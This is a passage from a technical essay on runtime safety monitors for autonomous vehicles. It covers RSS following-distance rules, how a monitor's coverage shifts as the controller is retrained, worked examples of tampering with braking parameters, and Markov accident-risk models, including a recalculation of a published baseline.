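They argue that a conventional monitor can have any two of three properties, simplicity, sensitivity and tolerance, but not all three. A monitor that never lets the car move is simple and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is simple and tolerant. To be both sensitive and tolerant, a monitor has to distinguish real dangers from harmless objects, which requires complex perception.

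The main example is snow. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than 10% of the lidar points ahead are too close. It will miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer points than that, but if the developer lowers the threshold, it will start braking for snowflakes. Software that filters out snow would help but would make the monitor harder to verify.

Jackson and colleagues consider automatic emergency braking, which is common in ordinary cars, not sensitive enough because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. They consider RSS both tolerant and sensitive because it uses the car's full perception system, but they think using that system also makes RSS unlikely to be verifiable.

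This verdict on RSS concerns its input, because researchers have already proved the following-distance formula by computer. A safety case could combine that proof with test results for perception, but it would then rest partly on statistics. The argument behind the verdict is not a proof, since Jackson and colleagues say only that the combination "seems inevitably" to require complex perception. They also accept that monitors without all three properties can still be useful.

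The properties are also matters of degree, and researchers can measure two of them. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines residual hazard as the danger that remains with a monitor in place, and availability cost as the useful operation lost to the monitor's interventions. A sensitive monitor has a low residual hazard, and a tolerant one has a low availability cost. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used these measures to compare several monitors for a perception system. Two standard machine-learned classifiers improved safety no more than a monitor that raised alarms at random, and had high availability costs. A more transparent monitor, built from readable fuzzy-logic rules that allow conditions to be partly true, left about as much residual hazard but was more tolerant, with a much lower availability cost.

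### Simpler ways to check the road

Jackson and colleagues propose that the controller should do the difficult perception and the monitor should check the evidence. With each command, the controller submits a certificate of sensor readings that show the command is safe. For driving straight ahead, these are lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance, since each point shows that the laser pulse met nothing on the way. The monitor checks that no point is too close, that the points span the lane and that the gaps between them are small. The controller may leave out points it classifies as snow, but if it leaves out a real obstacle, the remaining points have too large a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

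The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates with the confetti filtered out. When the team altered the controller to wrongly filter out the cables too, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificate, most of them in general-purpose libraries. The monitor is independent of the controller's interpretation of the road but not of its sensors, so a faulty lidar could cause errors in both.

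As built, the monitor is too strict for motorway driving. It treats every vehicle ahead as stationary and requires the whole stopping distance to be clear, so the car would have to keep much further back than RSS requires. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS criteria to certificates, but the controller would then also have to supply evidence of other vehicles' speeds.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a monitor does not need complex perception. A car has to detect obstacles to avoid a collision, but it does not have to identify them, so their detector does not classify objects. It uses an existing algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by the geometry of the lidar points. Because the algorithm is deterministic, they can work out in advance which obstacles it will detect, such as everything above a minimum height that increases with distance. A developer can use this to set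 a speed limit. For example, if the algorithm detects every relevant obstacle within 60 m, a car travelling at about 75 km/h that responds in 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in time for a stationary one.

This weakens Jackson's argument but doesn't quite defeat it. The detector's guarantee holds only under stated constraints, and it may require the car to drive more slowly. A monitor that doesn't classify objects may also brake for a paper bag, and Jackson and colleagues admit that theirs has the same problem. RSS also needs more than a map of occupied space, because it uses different parameter values and priorities for pedestrians and vehicles. Weast suggests that when the classification keeps changing, the car can use values that are safe whatever the object turns out to be. That would work here too, but would make the car more cautious.

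### One monitor, five controllers

Even a monitor with its own code and sensor can depend statistically on the controller. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this in the CARLA simulator by pairing the same monitor with a controller at five stages of its training.

The controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The monitor contained no machine learning and used a simulated lidar that the controller did not use. It compared successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching objects ahead, and braked when the car was running out of room to stop. It didn't use the RSS formulas, though it did a similar job.

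At each stage of training, the controller attempted 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. Terrosi and colleagues ran every trip without the monitor and recorded the controller's commands. They then replayed the trip with the monitor on, but did not let it brake until two seconds before the recorded crash. If a false alarm had slowed the car earlier, the car might never have met the hazard, and the test would not have shown whether the monitor could handle it.

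Coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented. The table gives results for light traffic (15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians) and for traffic with twice as many vehicles. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Training stage | Light traffic: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor | Twice the vehicles: crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
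|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The monitor helped at every stage, but it helped the best controller least. In light traffic, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42% between stages 2 and 5, but the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, so the monitored car crashed slightly more often at stage 5 than at stage 2. With twice as many vehicles, the controller's crash rate fell by 26%, but the monitored car's rose by 18%. The pattern was the same with twice as many pedestrians and with twice as many of both.

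Each controller made only 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip, so chance could explain the small rise in light traffic and perhaps even the 18%. The fall in coverage is too large to be explained by chance, and it happened at all four traffic levels.

The car was also far from roadworthy, crashing about once every 3.4 km without the monitor even at stage 5 in light traffic. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten steps a second. The replay method ignored these alarms, so it included crashes the monitor would prevent but not those it might cause, for instance by braking hard in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues present their figures as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles.

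### Why coverage does not carry over

A car's crash rate is, by definition, its controller's crash rate multiplied by (1 − coverage), where coverage is measured with that same controller. At stage 5 in light traffic, for example, 0.29 × 0.43 gives 0.125. The estimate is wrong when a developer measures coverage with one controller and applies it to the next. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the coverage from stage 2 would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, which is 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

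Coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevents, is an average over different hazards, weighted by how often the controller gets into each. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes into cars ahead but only 20% of crashes with cyclists coming from the side. Over a certain distance, the old controller alone would hit 80 cars and 20 cyclists. The monitor prevents 72 of the car crashes and 4 of the cyclist crashes, so coverage is 76% and 24 crashes remain. Retraining then makes the controller better at following cars but less cautious at junctions, so over the same distance it alone would hit 10 cars and 35 cyclists. The total falls from 100 crashes to 45, but the monitor now prevents only 9 of the car crashes and 7 of the cyclist crashes. Coverage drops to 36%, and 29 crashes remain.

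If the number of cyclist crashes had stayed at 20, coverage would still have fallen, to 43%, but only 17 crashes would have remained. So a fall in coverage doesn't by itself mean that the car is less safe. The car becomes less safe only if the new controller more often runs into a hazard that the monitor handles badly.

This removes some of the appeal of a separate monitor. When the developer retrains the controller, earlier measurements of the monitor's coverage are no longer valid, although proofs about the monitor's rules still are. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

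The RSS proof is less vulnerable because it covers the worst case. If its premises hold, a monitor that acts early enough to enforce the following distance will prevent the AV from hitting the car in front, whatever the controller commands. But the controller affects how often the premises hold. If it learns to drive faster in heavy rain, for example, the monitor's sensors have to work in worse conditions, and the RSS formulas will not reflect the change.

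Coverage may also vary less when the monitor is very good. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a machine-learned planner with a fallback layer that replaces unsafe plans. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, and the number remaining was close to zero however mature the planner was. It also increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. Much of the difference from Terrosi's results may arise because Terrosi's monitor had to find the obstacles itself, whereas this layer mostly checks plans against the road layout and the predicted movements of other road users.

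More recent designs add further channels. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a system that chooses between several driving channels and a fallback trajectory. Its three-channel version was safer than every two-channel system in the comparison. The system still needs a capable fallback planner, and it cannot yet choose the least dangerous option when all of them are about to become dangerous. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes two independent perception paths, one based on AI and one deterministic, each with its own monitor. This design addresses the missed pedestrian more directly than an RSS check on a shared object list can.

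Measuring how well such combinations work is still difficult. In April 2026, Popov listed asymmetric systems, such as a controller paired with a simpler monitor, among the open challenges in AV safety assessment. He, Strigini and a third colleague had written a paper on estimating the effectiveness of run-time error detection, but had not yet submitted it to a journal.

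## What tampering with the rules does to the guarantee

A monitor with its own code, computer and sensors can still fail to protect anyone if somebody has changed its rules. Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023) warn in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks on Perception* that if an AV was certified as safe because it had a good monitor, an adversary who alters the monitor's rules may make the car unsafe. They model the alteration only as a higher failure rate for the monitor and do not consider which rule changed. The RSS formulas allow a more specific analysis.

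### What counts as tampering

Tampering is the deliberate, unauthorised alteration of the monitor's rules. It can change a formula, a parameter value, the situations the rules cover or the response they require. It need not be malicious. For example, an owner who shortens the following distance because other drivers keep cutting in has tampered with the rules. A manufacturer that installs a newly approved rule set is not tampering, because the change is authorised.

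Other events can also defeat an RSS monitor:

| Event | Does the car hold the approved rule set? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | No | The monitor correctly applies a rule that nobody approved |
| Accidental fault | Not always | A memory error or a bug changes a rule or its result |
| Deceived sensors | Yes | The monitor applies the right rules to a false picture of the road |
| Disabled monitor | Yes | Nothing applies the rules |
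| Provocative driving | Yes | Another driver creates a danger on purpose |
| Poor parameter choice | Yes | The approved rules do not suit the car or the road |

An accidental fault can leave the same wrong number in memory as tampering. But many memory errors produce absurd values that a simple check would catch, whereas someone tampering with the rules can choose a value that looks reasonable.

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on perception into those that alter the car's surroundings and those that feed a false signal directly into a sensor. It criticizes studies of these attacks for rarely establishing whether the car then does anything dangerous. It is easier to determine whether altering an RSS rule would make the car do something dangerous, because the effect follows from a formula.

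Curran and colleagues also describe research in which an adversary plans one car's movements to endanger another. RSS handles some of these attacks regardless of the driver's motives. The same worst-case assumption covers a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² out of spite and one who brakes that hard for a dog. The proof fails only if a driver exceeds the assumed limits, whether or not that driver is hostile.

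The difference between a disabled monitor and an altered one also appears in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cyber security. Its list of possible effects of an attack separates vehicle functions that stop working from software that keeps running with altered performance. Another entry covers altered software with no operational effect, which would include a changed value that no formula uses. The regulation also lists falsified configuration parameters of a vehicle's key functions, such as brake data, among the threats that manufacturers must consider, and a change to b_min fits that description fairly well.

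An authorised but poor choice of parameters is the hardest case to distinguish from tampering, because the physical result can be identical. If a car brakes at 4 m/s², a formula that assumes 8 m/s² is equally dangerous whether an intruder or a committee set the number. But a poor choice appears in the safety case, where an assessor can find it and object. After tampering, the safety case describes rules the car is not using, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the problem.

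### How the certificate loses its support

The argument from a changed rule to a lost guarantee has four steps:

1. The proof shows that a safety condition and a proper response, used together, prevent collisions.
2. The manufacturer offers the proof as evidence in its safety case, and an authority approves the vehicle partly on the strength of it.
3. The vehicle runs whatever rule set its memory holds.
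4. If that is not the approved rule set, the approval still stands, but the evidence behind it no longer applies to this vehicle.

Regulators have recently given safety cases a larger role. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists as UN Regulation No. 185. A safety-case approach is central to the regulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring its performance on the road. A manufacturer whose cars have an RSS monitor could include the RSS proof in its safety case.

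An authority approves a type of vehicle, but every car carries its own copy of the rules. For cyber-security approval, UNECE distinguishes types by the manufacturer's designation and by the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces. Changing b_min affects neither, so the altered car still belongs to the approved type. Under a related UN regulation on software updates, each software version in each vehicle type should have a unique identification number, according to the certification company UL Solutions. But the number by itself cannot show that the software in a particular car still matches the version it identifies.

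Tampering with the rules leaves the car's safety certificate unsupported, because there is no longer a reason to believe that the monitor will prevent a collision when the controller makes a mistake. The certificate may still be correct. The altered car may drive for years without a crash, and some alterations make the rules stricter.

The RSS theorem holds for any values with b_min below b_max, so it can still apply after b_min is changed. It does so only if the safety condition and the proper response use the same value of b_min and the car's brakes can achieve that deceleration.

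### A changed braking value at 30 m/s

In the motorway example, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the approved rules require a gap of 69.9 m. Suppose that somebody changes b_min from 4 to 8 m/s² in the distance formula, but the monitor still brakes at only 4 m/s² when it intervenes. The formula now credits the AV with a braking distance of 58.52 m instead of 117.05 m. The accepted gap falls to

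9 + 0.09 + 58.52 − 56.25 ≈ 11.4 m.

At 30 m/s, the AV covers that distance in less than 0.4 seconds.

Now the front car brakes at 8 m/s², as RSS assumes it might. In the worst case, the AV accelerates at 2 m/s² for its response time of 0.3 s and then brakes at 4 m/s². From then on, while both cars are moving, the gap in metres t seconds after the front car began to brake is

gap = 11.63 − 1.8t − 2t².

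The gap between the cars reaches zero after 2.0 seconds. By then the front car has slowed to 14.0 m/s but the AV only to 23.8 m/s, so they collide at a closing speed of 9.8 m/s (35 km/h). From a gap of 69.9 m, the same manoeuvre would have stopped the AV just behind the front car.

Unless the AV does more than the monitor requires, it will hit the front car if that car brakes to a standstill at more than about 3.9 m/s², a threshold below emergency braking.

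The guarantee fails before the front car brakes. The proof assumes that the AV can always stop behind the front car by braking at b_min, which was no longer true once the gap fell below 69.9 m and the monitor did not respond.

### The condition and the response have to agree

A b_min of 8 m/s² can be a valid value. If the monitor also brakes at 8 m/s² when it intervenes, and the car's brakes and tyres can deliver this, an AV that starts 11.4 m behind the front car stops just behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that b_min can be higher for an automated car than for a human driver, because an automated car can brake more effectively.

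Larger changes to the rules can also preserve the guarantee. *Vision Zero* fits a different braking profile into RSS, for systems that assist human drivers, and keeps the formal guarantees. The safe distance must be long enough for the new profile to stop the car in time. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) states this requirement as a lemma, and anyone who changes the condition or the response has to check that the lemma still holds for the two together.

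Setting b_min to exactly 8 m/s² also creates a formal problem, because it makes b_min equal to b_max. Hasuo calls the assumption that b_min is smaller than b_max crucial to the proof, so the theorem as stated does not cover this case. The formula still gives the right distance, because two cars that brake equally hard keep the same difference in speed until one of them stops. The theorem does cover a b_min of 7.9 m/s² with a matching response, for which the safe gap is 12.1 m.

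A matching change can keep the proof valid and still leave the car less safe. Under the approved rules, an AV that can brake at 8 m/s² has a reserve, so if the front car brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the AV can still stop with about 40 m to spare by braking at 8 m/s². With the matching change, the AV has no reserve and hits the front car in the same situation. It also needs a dry road and good tyres every time, and braking that hard can cause the car behind to run into it.

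### Weaker rules and stricter rules

Changes to the rules can weaken the safety condition, weaken the response, narrow the scope of the rules or make the car too cautious. The table compares changes to the condition and the response in the same worst case, where the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the AV does no more than the monitor requires.

| Change | Accepted gap | Braking by the AV | Result |
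|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 m | 4 m/s² | Stops just behind |
| Condition assumes b_min = 6 m/s² | 30.9 m | 4 m/s² | Hits at 57 km/h |
| Condition assumes b_min = 8 m/s² | 11.4 m | 4 m/s² | Hits at 35 km/h |
| Condition assumes b_max = 4 m/s² | 13.6 m | 4 m/s² | Hits at 39 km/h |
| Condition assumes ρ = 0 | 56.3 m | 4 m/s² | Hits at 38 km/h |
| Response brakes at 2 m/s² | 69.9 m | 2 m/s² | Hits at 78 km/h |
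| Condition and response both use 8 m/s² | 11.4 m | 8 m/s² | Stops just behind |

A weaker condition makes the monitor respond too late, but a larger change does not necessarily cause a more severe crash. Raising b_min to 6 m/s² leads to a harder impact than raising it to 8 m/s², because at 6 m/s² the front car has almost stopped by the time the AV reaches it. At 8 m/s² the gap is shorter, so gentler braking by the front car is enough to cause a collision.

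If the response is too weak, the monitor detects the danger on time but does too little to avoid it. Halving the braking from 4 to 2 m/s² causes the worst crash in the table, even though the safety condition is unchanged. A response can also end too early. A Simplex monitor may wait for some margin before it returns control from the backup controller to the main one. If a change removed this margin, the main controller could immediately create the same danger again.

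Narrowing the scope of the rules removes some situations from the monitor's supervision. Suppose the rule set no longer covers pedestrians, and an AV is driving towards a woman standing in the road. Perception reports her position correctly, but the monitor has no rule to apply, so it approves the controller's command to continue. The rules for following other cars and their proofs are still correct, but they do not cover pedestrians.

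If tampering makes the rules too cautious, the proof that the AV will not hit the car in front still holds. But if the rules assume that the front car can stop instantly, the AV must keep 126 m away at 30 m/s. An AV 80 m behind another car would then brake, even though the approved rules allow that distance and nobody nearby can see a reason to brake. The car behind may then hit the AV. An even stricter rule set could stop the AV in a motorway lane and keep it there.

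In Kosari and colleagues' model, a car that reacts to a hazard that does not exist can surprise other drivers and cause an accident. But they set the rate of such false hazards to zero in their experiments and left attacks that cause false alarms to future work. Under RSS, the driver behind would usually be at fault, as with the car that brakes at shadows, but people could still be hurt. A certificate of no unreasonable risk therefore loses its support in this case too.

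### Why the change can stay unnoticed

At 30 m/s, the approved condition and the one with b_min set to 8 m/s² give the same result most of the time. Both allow gaps of more than 69.9 m and require braking below 11.4 m. The results differ only between these distances, and even there the AV usually comes to no harm, because a collision also requires the front car to brake firmly and the controller to respond too weakly or too late.

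In Kosari and colleagues' model, a good monitor and a corrupted one are also indistinguishable during hazard-free periods. The road alternates between these periods and hazards, and the monitor affects only how a hazard ends.

Tests for broken hardware do not detect the tampering either, because the monitor calculates correctly with the wrong number. It produces its results on time and reports no error. The only visible sign may be that it overrides the controller less often, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in the controller.

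How long the change stays hidden depends partly on how many cars have it. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous combination of a braking car and a controller error occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving. A single altered robotaxi that drives ten hours a day would encounter it about once every 27 years on average, and a fleet of 1,000 would encounter it about once every ten days. The change could therefore go unnoticed for the whole life of a single car, but would probably show up in a fleet's crash figures within weeks.

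Excessive caution is much easier to notice, because the car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. A narrower scope can go unnoticed the longest, because nobody learns that a rule is missing until the situation it covered arises. For example, driving on a motorway won't reveal that a rule about children running out from behind parked cars is missing.

Even a crash might not reveal the change. UN News reports that the new UN regulation requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data, but a recording that shows a gap of 11.4 m and a verdict of "safe" is consistent with a monitor that is working correctly. To detect the change, investigators would also need to know which rule set produced the verdict and compare it with the approved one.

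### Would a good controller still drive safely?

One could object that tampering matters little if the controller is good. A sensible controller does not follow another car at 11.4 m on a motorway, even if the monitor permits it. If it also brakes in time, the monitor never has to intervene, so a corrupted monitor does no damage.

The objection is right about most trips. It also implies an upper limit on the harm from some kinds of tampering. If a monitor only limits the controller's commands, and the tampering only makes it intervene later, more weakly or in fewer situations, then at worst the monitor usually does nothing, and the car is about as safe as it would be with the controller alone. If the controller rarely makes a dangerous mistake, the added risk is small.

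The developer added the monitor because nobody could show that the controller was good enough. A developer who answers the threat of tampering by saying that the controller is good enough relies on the claim that the monitor was meant to make unnecessary. A developer with strong independent evidence for that claim could give this answer, but then the safety case should rest on that evidence and not on the RSS proof.

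Changing the rules may also make a good controller unsafe. Some planners use RSS distances to choose manoeuvres, as the research car in Luxembourg did. If the planner and the monitor read their parameter values from the same place, a changed b_min makes both treat 11.4 m as enough. The controller then closes to a gap it would otherwise have avoided, and the monitor does not intervene.

The objection fails when the monitor can override a controller's correct commands. An over-cautious monitor overrides good commands along with bad ones. A weakened response can do the same in a Simplex arrangement, where the monitor switches to a backup controller. Suppose the front car brakes at 8 m/s² from 69.9 m ahead. A good controller that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.3 seconds at constant speed would stop with 42 m to spare. If the monitor instead switches to a backup controller that tampering has limited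 to 2 m/s², the AV can hit the stopped car at 78 km/h, so a corrupted monitor in this design can be worse than no monitor.

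## How much accident risk depends on the monitor

The harm a corrupted monitor does depends on how often the car gets into danger and how often the controller then makes a mistake that the monitor should have caught. The RSS proof addresses neither frequency. Popov and researchers at Intel built models to estimate the resulting accident risk, and Kosari and colleagues extended one of those models to include attacks.

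### Six states and a German motorway

The basic model comes from Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. It is built around road hazards, which are temporary traffic situations that can lead to an accident. At any moment the car is in one of six states:

- normal driving, with no hazard
- a hazard that perception detected at once
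- a hazard that perception has overlooked
- a hazard that perception detected late
- a false alarm, when perception reports a hazard that isn't there
- an accident, which ends the run

The car starts in normal driving and moves between states at random times. A hazard that perception detects at once either passes or becomes an accident. An overlooked hazard can do the same, or perception can detect it late, which leaves the car less time to respond. The researchers calculate the chance that the car has had an accident at 1,000-hour intervals from 100 to 9,100 hours. The longest period is more than a year of non-stop driving, or about a million kilometres at the speeds they consider.

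They took the timing of hazards from highD, a collection of drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways, using only speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. They counted a situation as a hazard if the rear car could reach the front car within five seconds by accelerating at 2 m/s² while the front car braked, typically at 2 m/s². On average, hazards lasted 4.2 seconds, with 18 seconds of normal driving between them. To find out how long an object goes undetected, they ran a lidar-based detector on recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft and settled on averages of 0.8 to 3.2 seconds.

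This definition of a hazard is broad. It includes any time two cars travelling at 30 m/s are less than 50 m apart, which is common on a motorway. An AV that keeps the RSS distance of 69.9 m from our earlier example would meet fewer such hazards than the drivers in the recordings, but the model assumes it meets as many.

The model also assumes that the times between events follow exponential distributions, which fit the recordings only roughly. This probably matters little, because when accidents are rare, the time to an accident is close to exponentially distributed even if the time spent in each state is not. Popov cites this result, published by Littlewood in 1975, in his 2026 keynote.

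### Why one failure in a million is too many

In the model, if the safety monitor is imperfect, a hazard can end in an accident even when perception detects it at once. If this never happens and perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours is just under 2%. If it happens with one in a million detected hazards, the probability rises above 80%, and with two in a million it is almost 100%.

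We can check the size of this result by hand. One period of normal driving and one hazard together take about 22.4 seconds, so the car meets about 160 hazards an hour, or 1.46 million in 9,100 hours. With a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each time, the expected number of accidents is 1.46. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.46), or 77%. If we leave out the time taken up by the hazards themselves, there are 1.8 million hazards and the chance is 83%. The published result is therefore about the right size. (Popov's keynote slides attach failure rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ to the same two curves, but the arithmetic fits the values in the 2022 paper.)

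Popov and colleagues take 10⁻⁵ severe accidents per hour as the level of a human driver. At 160 hazards an hour, a failure chance of 10⁻⁶ per hazard gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, which is 16 times too many. To reach the human level, the car could have an accident in only one of every 16 million hazards. Most of these hazards are mild, and a human driver who has one severe accident in 100,000 hours also faces 16 million of them in that time.

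The result is limited evidence about monitors because the model doesn't separate the monitor from the controller. Its failure chance covers everything that can go wrong after perception has detected the hazard, including the controller's mistake and the monitor's failure to correct it. For example, if the controller responded dangerously to one hazard in 100,000 and the monitor caught 90% of those errors, the combined failure chance would be 10⁻⁶, even though the monitor misses one error in ten.

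The model also makes the monitor look more important than perception, but this depends on the values chosen. With the paper's lower values, an overlooked hazard has only about a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an accident. If perception overlooks one hazard in 10,000, this adds about 10⁻⁸ to the accident risk per hazard, roughly a ninetieth of what a 10⁻⁶ chance of monitor failure adds. But the researchers cite an empirical estimate that perception misses 1% of objects. With that value, overlooked hazards alone would give the car an 80% chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, about the same as the imperfect monitor.

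False alarms barely affected the results, but the researchers had assumed that at most one in 100,000 leads to an accident. The results therefore do not show that an over-cautious rule set is harmless.

### Adding intersections and speed

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, divide driving into eight conditions, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and braking or not. They use braking at 2 m/s² or more as a proxy for a hazard. They classify accidents above 15 m/s as serious and those below it as minor. They took the rates of moving between conditions from a private dataset of human driving on multi-lane roads, at speeds up to 80 km/h.

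The extra detail shows that overlooking a hazard adds more to the risk of serious accidents between intersections than at them, because the car does more of its fast driving there. At low speed, overlooking a hazard is more harmful at intersections. A developer could use such results to decide which part of perception to improve first.

In this model, accident risk also depends on the failure rate of the driving policy, which includes both the planner and the safety monitor. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours was a little over 3%, with minor accidents more common than serious ones. At 10⁻⁶, it was well below 1%.

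These figures are far lower than the 80% from 2022, but the two models seem to use different units. The 2022 model's 10⁻⁶ is a chance per hazard. The 2025 model's values appear to be rates per hour spent in hazards, because a chance of 10⁻⁵ per hazard would make an accident almost certain over 9,100 hours, while a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives about 3% if the car spends a third of its time braking. The 2022 value converts to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour in hazards, which is 86 times the 2025 model's higher rate of 10⁻⁵. The lower accident probabilities therefore don't show that monitors have become less critical.

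In a further study, the researchers made the driving policy fail up to 1,000 times as often after a late detection as after a timely one. This had little effect, because perception and the driving policy both had to fail on the same hazard. Failures after timely detection dominated the result because they did not require perception to fail too.

The model is more useful before developers have much accident data, when designers have to decide how reliable each part of the car needs to be. Popov and colleagues do not present it as a replacement for road data. Developers could in principle estimate the failure rates by counting how many hazards end in accidents, but by the time they had seen enough accidents for a precise estimate, they could measure the accident rate directly.

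### Adding attacks

Kosari and colleagues added to the 2022 model a second, simpler one in which the car's software is either sound or compromised. An attack occurs once every ten hours of operation on average, and half succeed, so a car is compromised after 20 hours on average. It stays compromised for an average of 10,000 hours, until a reset restores it.

A successful attack multiplies one or more rates or probabilities in the hazard model. The researchers defined five kinds of damage, which they call vulnerability modes, and ran seven experiments: a baseline, one for each mode, and one with all five together.

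| What a successful attack changes | Factor | Chance of an accident in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | – | 0.417% |
| The monitor fails more often when perception detects the hazard at once | 10 | 14% |
| Perception overlooks a hazard for longer | 1,000 | 0.419% |
| Perception overlooks more hazards | 10 | 0.417% |
| The monitor fails more often when perception detects the hazard late | 10 | 0.417% |
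| The monitor fails more often when perception overlooks the hazard | 10 | 0.417% |
| All five | As above | Over 90% |

Taken at face value, these results make the monitor by far the most important thing to protect. In the model, 95% of hazards are detected in time, and Kosari and colleagues explain that nothing else counters a higher accident rate after timely detection. The other modes mostly affect the remaining 5%. They also warn against adding up the effects of separate attacks, because the combination was much worse than its parts.

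### A baseline that is too low

The baseline of 0.417% looks wrong. The following check is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's own numbers.

Without attacks, the risk per hour should stay the same, because neither the road nor the car changes. In the published baseline, the chance of an accident is 0.417% after the first 100 hours, but the next 1,000 hours add 0.044 percentage points, which means the risk per hour falls by a factor of more than 90.

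The paper describes attacks as disabled in the baseline, but the curve looks as if attacks were still happening and accidents stopped once an attack succeeded. The scale factors could explain this. The researchers write that they started with all of them at 0 and then activated them one at a time, but a factor that multiplies an accident rate has to be 1 to leave the rate unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the accidents altogether.

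To test this explanation, we can assume that accidents happen only while the car is uncompromised. With the paper's attack and reset rates, the car is uncompromised for an average of 20.0 of the first 100 hours, so matching the published baseline at 100 hours requires an accident rate of about 2.09 × 10⁻⁴ per uncompromised hour. Later, the car is uncompromised only about 0.2% of the time, between a reset and the next successful attack. The table compares the predictions with the published baseline. The rate was fitted to the first row, so only the other rows test the explanation.

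| Hours of operation | Average uncompromised hours | Predicted, if accidents stop after an attack | Published baseline | Expected with no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.417% | 0.417% | 2.1% |
| 1,100 | 22.1 | 0.461% | 0.461% | 21% |
| 5,100 | 30.1 | 0.627% | 0.626% | 66% |
| 9,100 | 38.1 | 0.792% | 0.791% | 85% |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. The paper's other figures also support a higher baseline. Its accident and recovery rates imply that a hazard detected immediately has a 1.17-in-a-million chance of ending in an accident. With 160 hazards an hour, 95% of them detected immediately, these hazards alone would cause 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, or a 1.8% chance of an accident in 100 hours. The 2022 model had nearly the same failure chance and gave an accident probability above 80% after 9,100 hours, whereas this paper's published baseline is below 1%.

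The chance of an accident in 100 hours without attacks should therefore be about 2%. The 14% for a compromised monitor agrees with a hand calculation, which gives 13.8% with the other factors set to 1. Tampering with the monitor thus raises the risk over the first 100 hours about sevenfold, not 34-fold as the published figures imply. The increase is less than tenfold mainly because the car runs for an average of 20 hours before it is compromised. After that, its accident rate is nearly nine times the normal one.

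The ranking of the other modes is less secure. If accidents stop after a successful attack, overlooking more hazards cannot add any, so the experiment could not have shown that this mode is harmless. We can roughly estimate its real effect. Of the 2.09 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per hour, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ come from hazards the car detects immediately, which leaves 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ from those it overlooks. If the car overlooked 50% of hazards instead of 5%, the smaller part would grow tenfold and the larger part would shrink by almost half, so the total accident rate would roughly double.

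A compromised monitor would probably still rank first, but confirming this and ranking the other four modes would require rerunning the model with the unused factors set to 1. The rerun would also show how surprising the combined result is. Some of the extra danger is real, because ten times as many overlooked hazards, each ten times as likely to end in an accident, cause a hundred times as many accidents. But the published comparison uses single-mode results that are too low. The combined attack also makes perception overlook hazards for 1,000 times as long, about an hour instead of a few seconds, which probably accounts for much of the 90%.

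The researchers' point about combinations still holds after the correction. Engineers often analyse one failure at a time because two unrelated parts seldom break at once. But an adversary has no reason to tamper in only one way, so analysing each kind of tampering separately can miss the worst case.

### What the tenfold factor means

The tenfold rise in monitor failures is an assumption. Kosari and colleagues chose factors that would raise the rate or probability of an accident at least tenfold.

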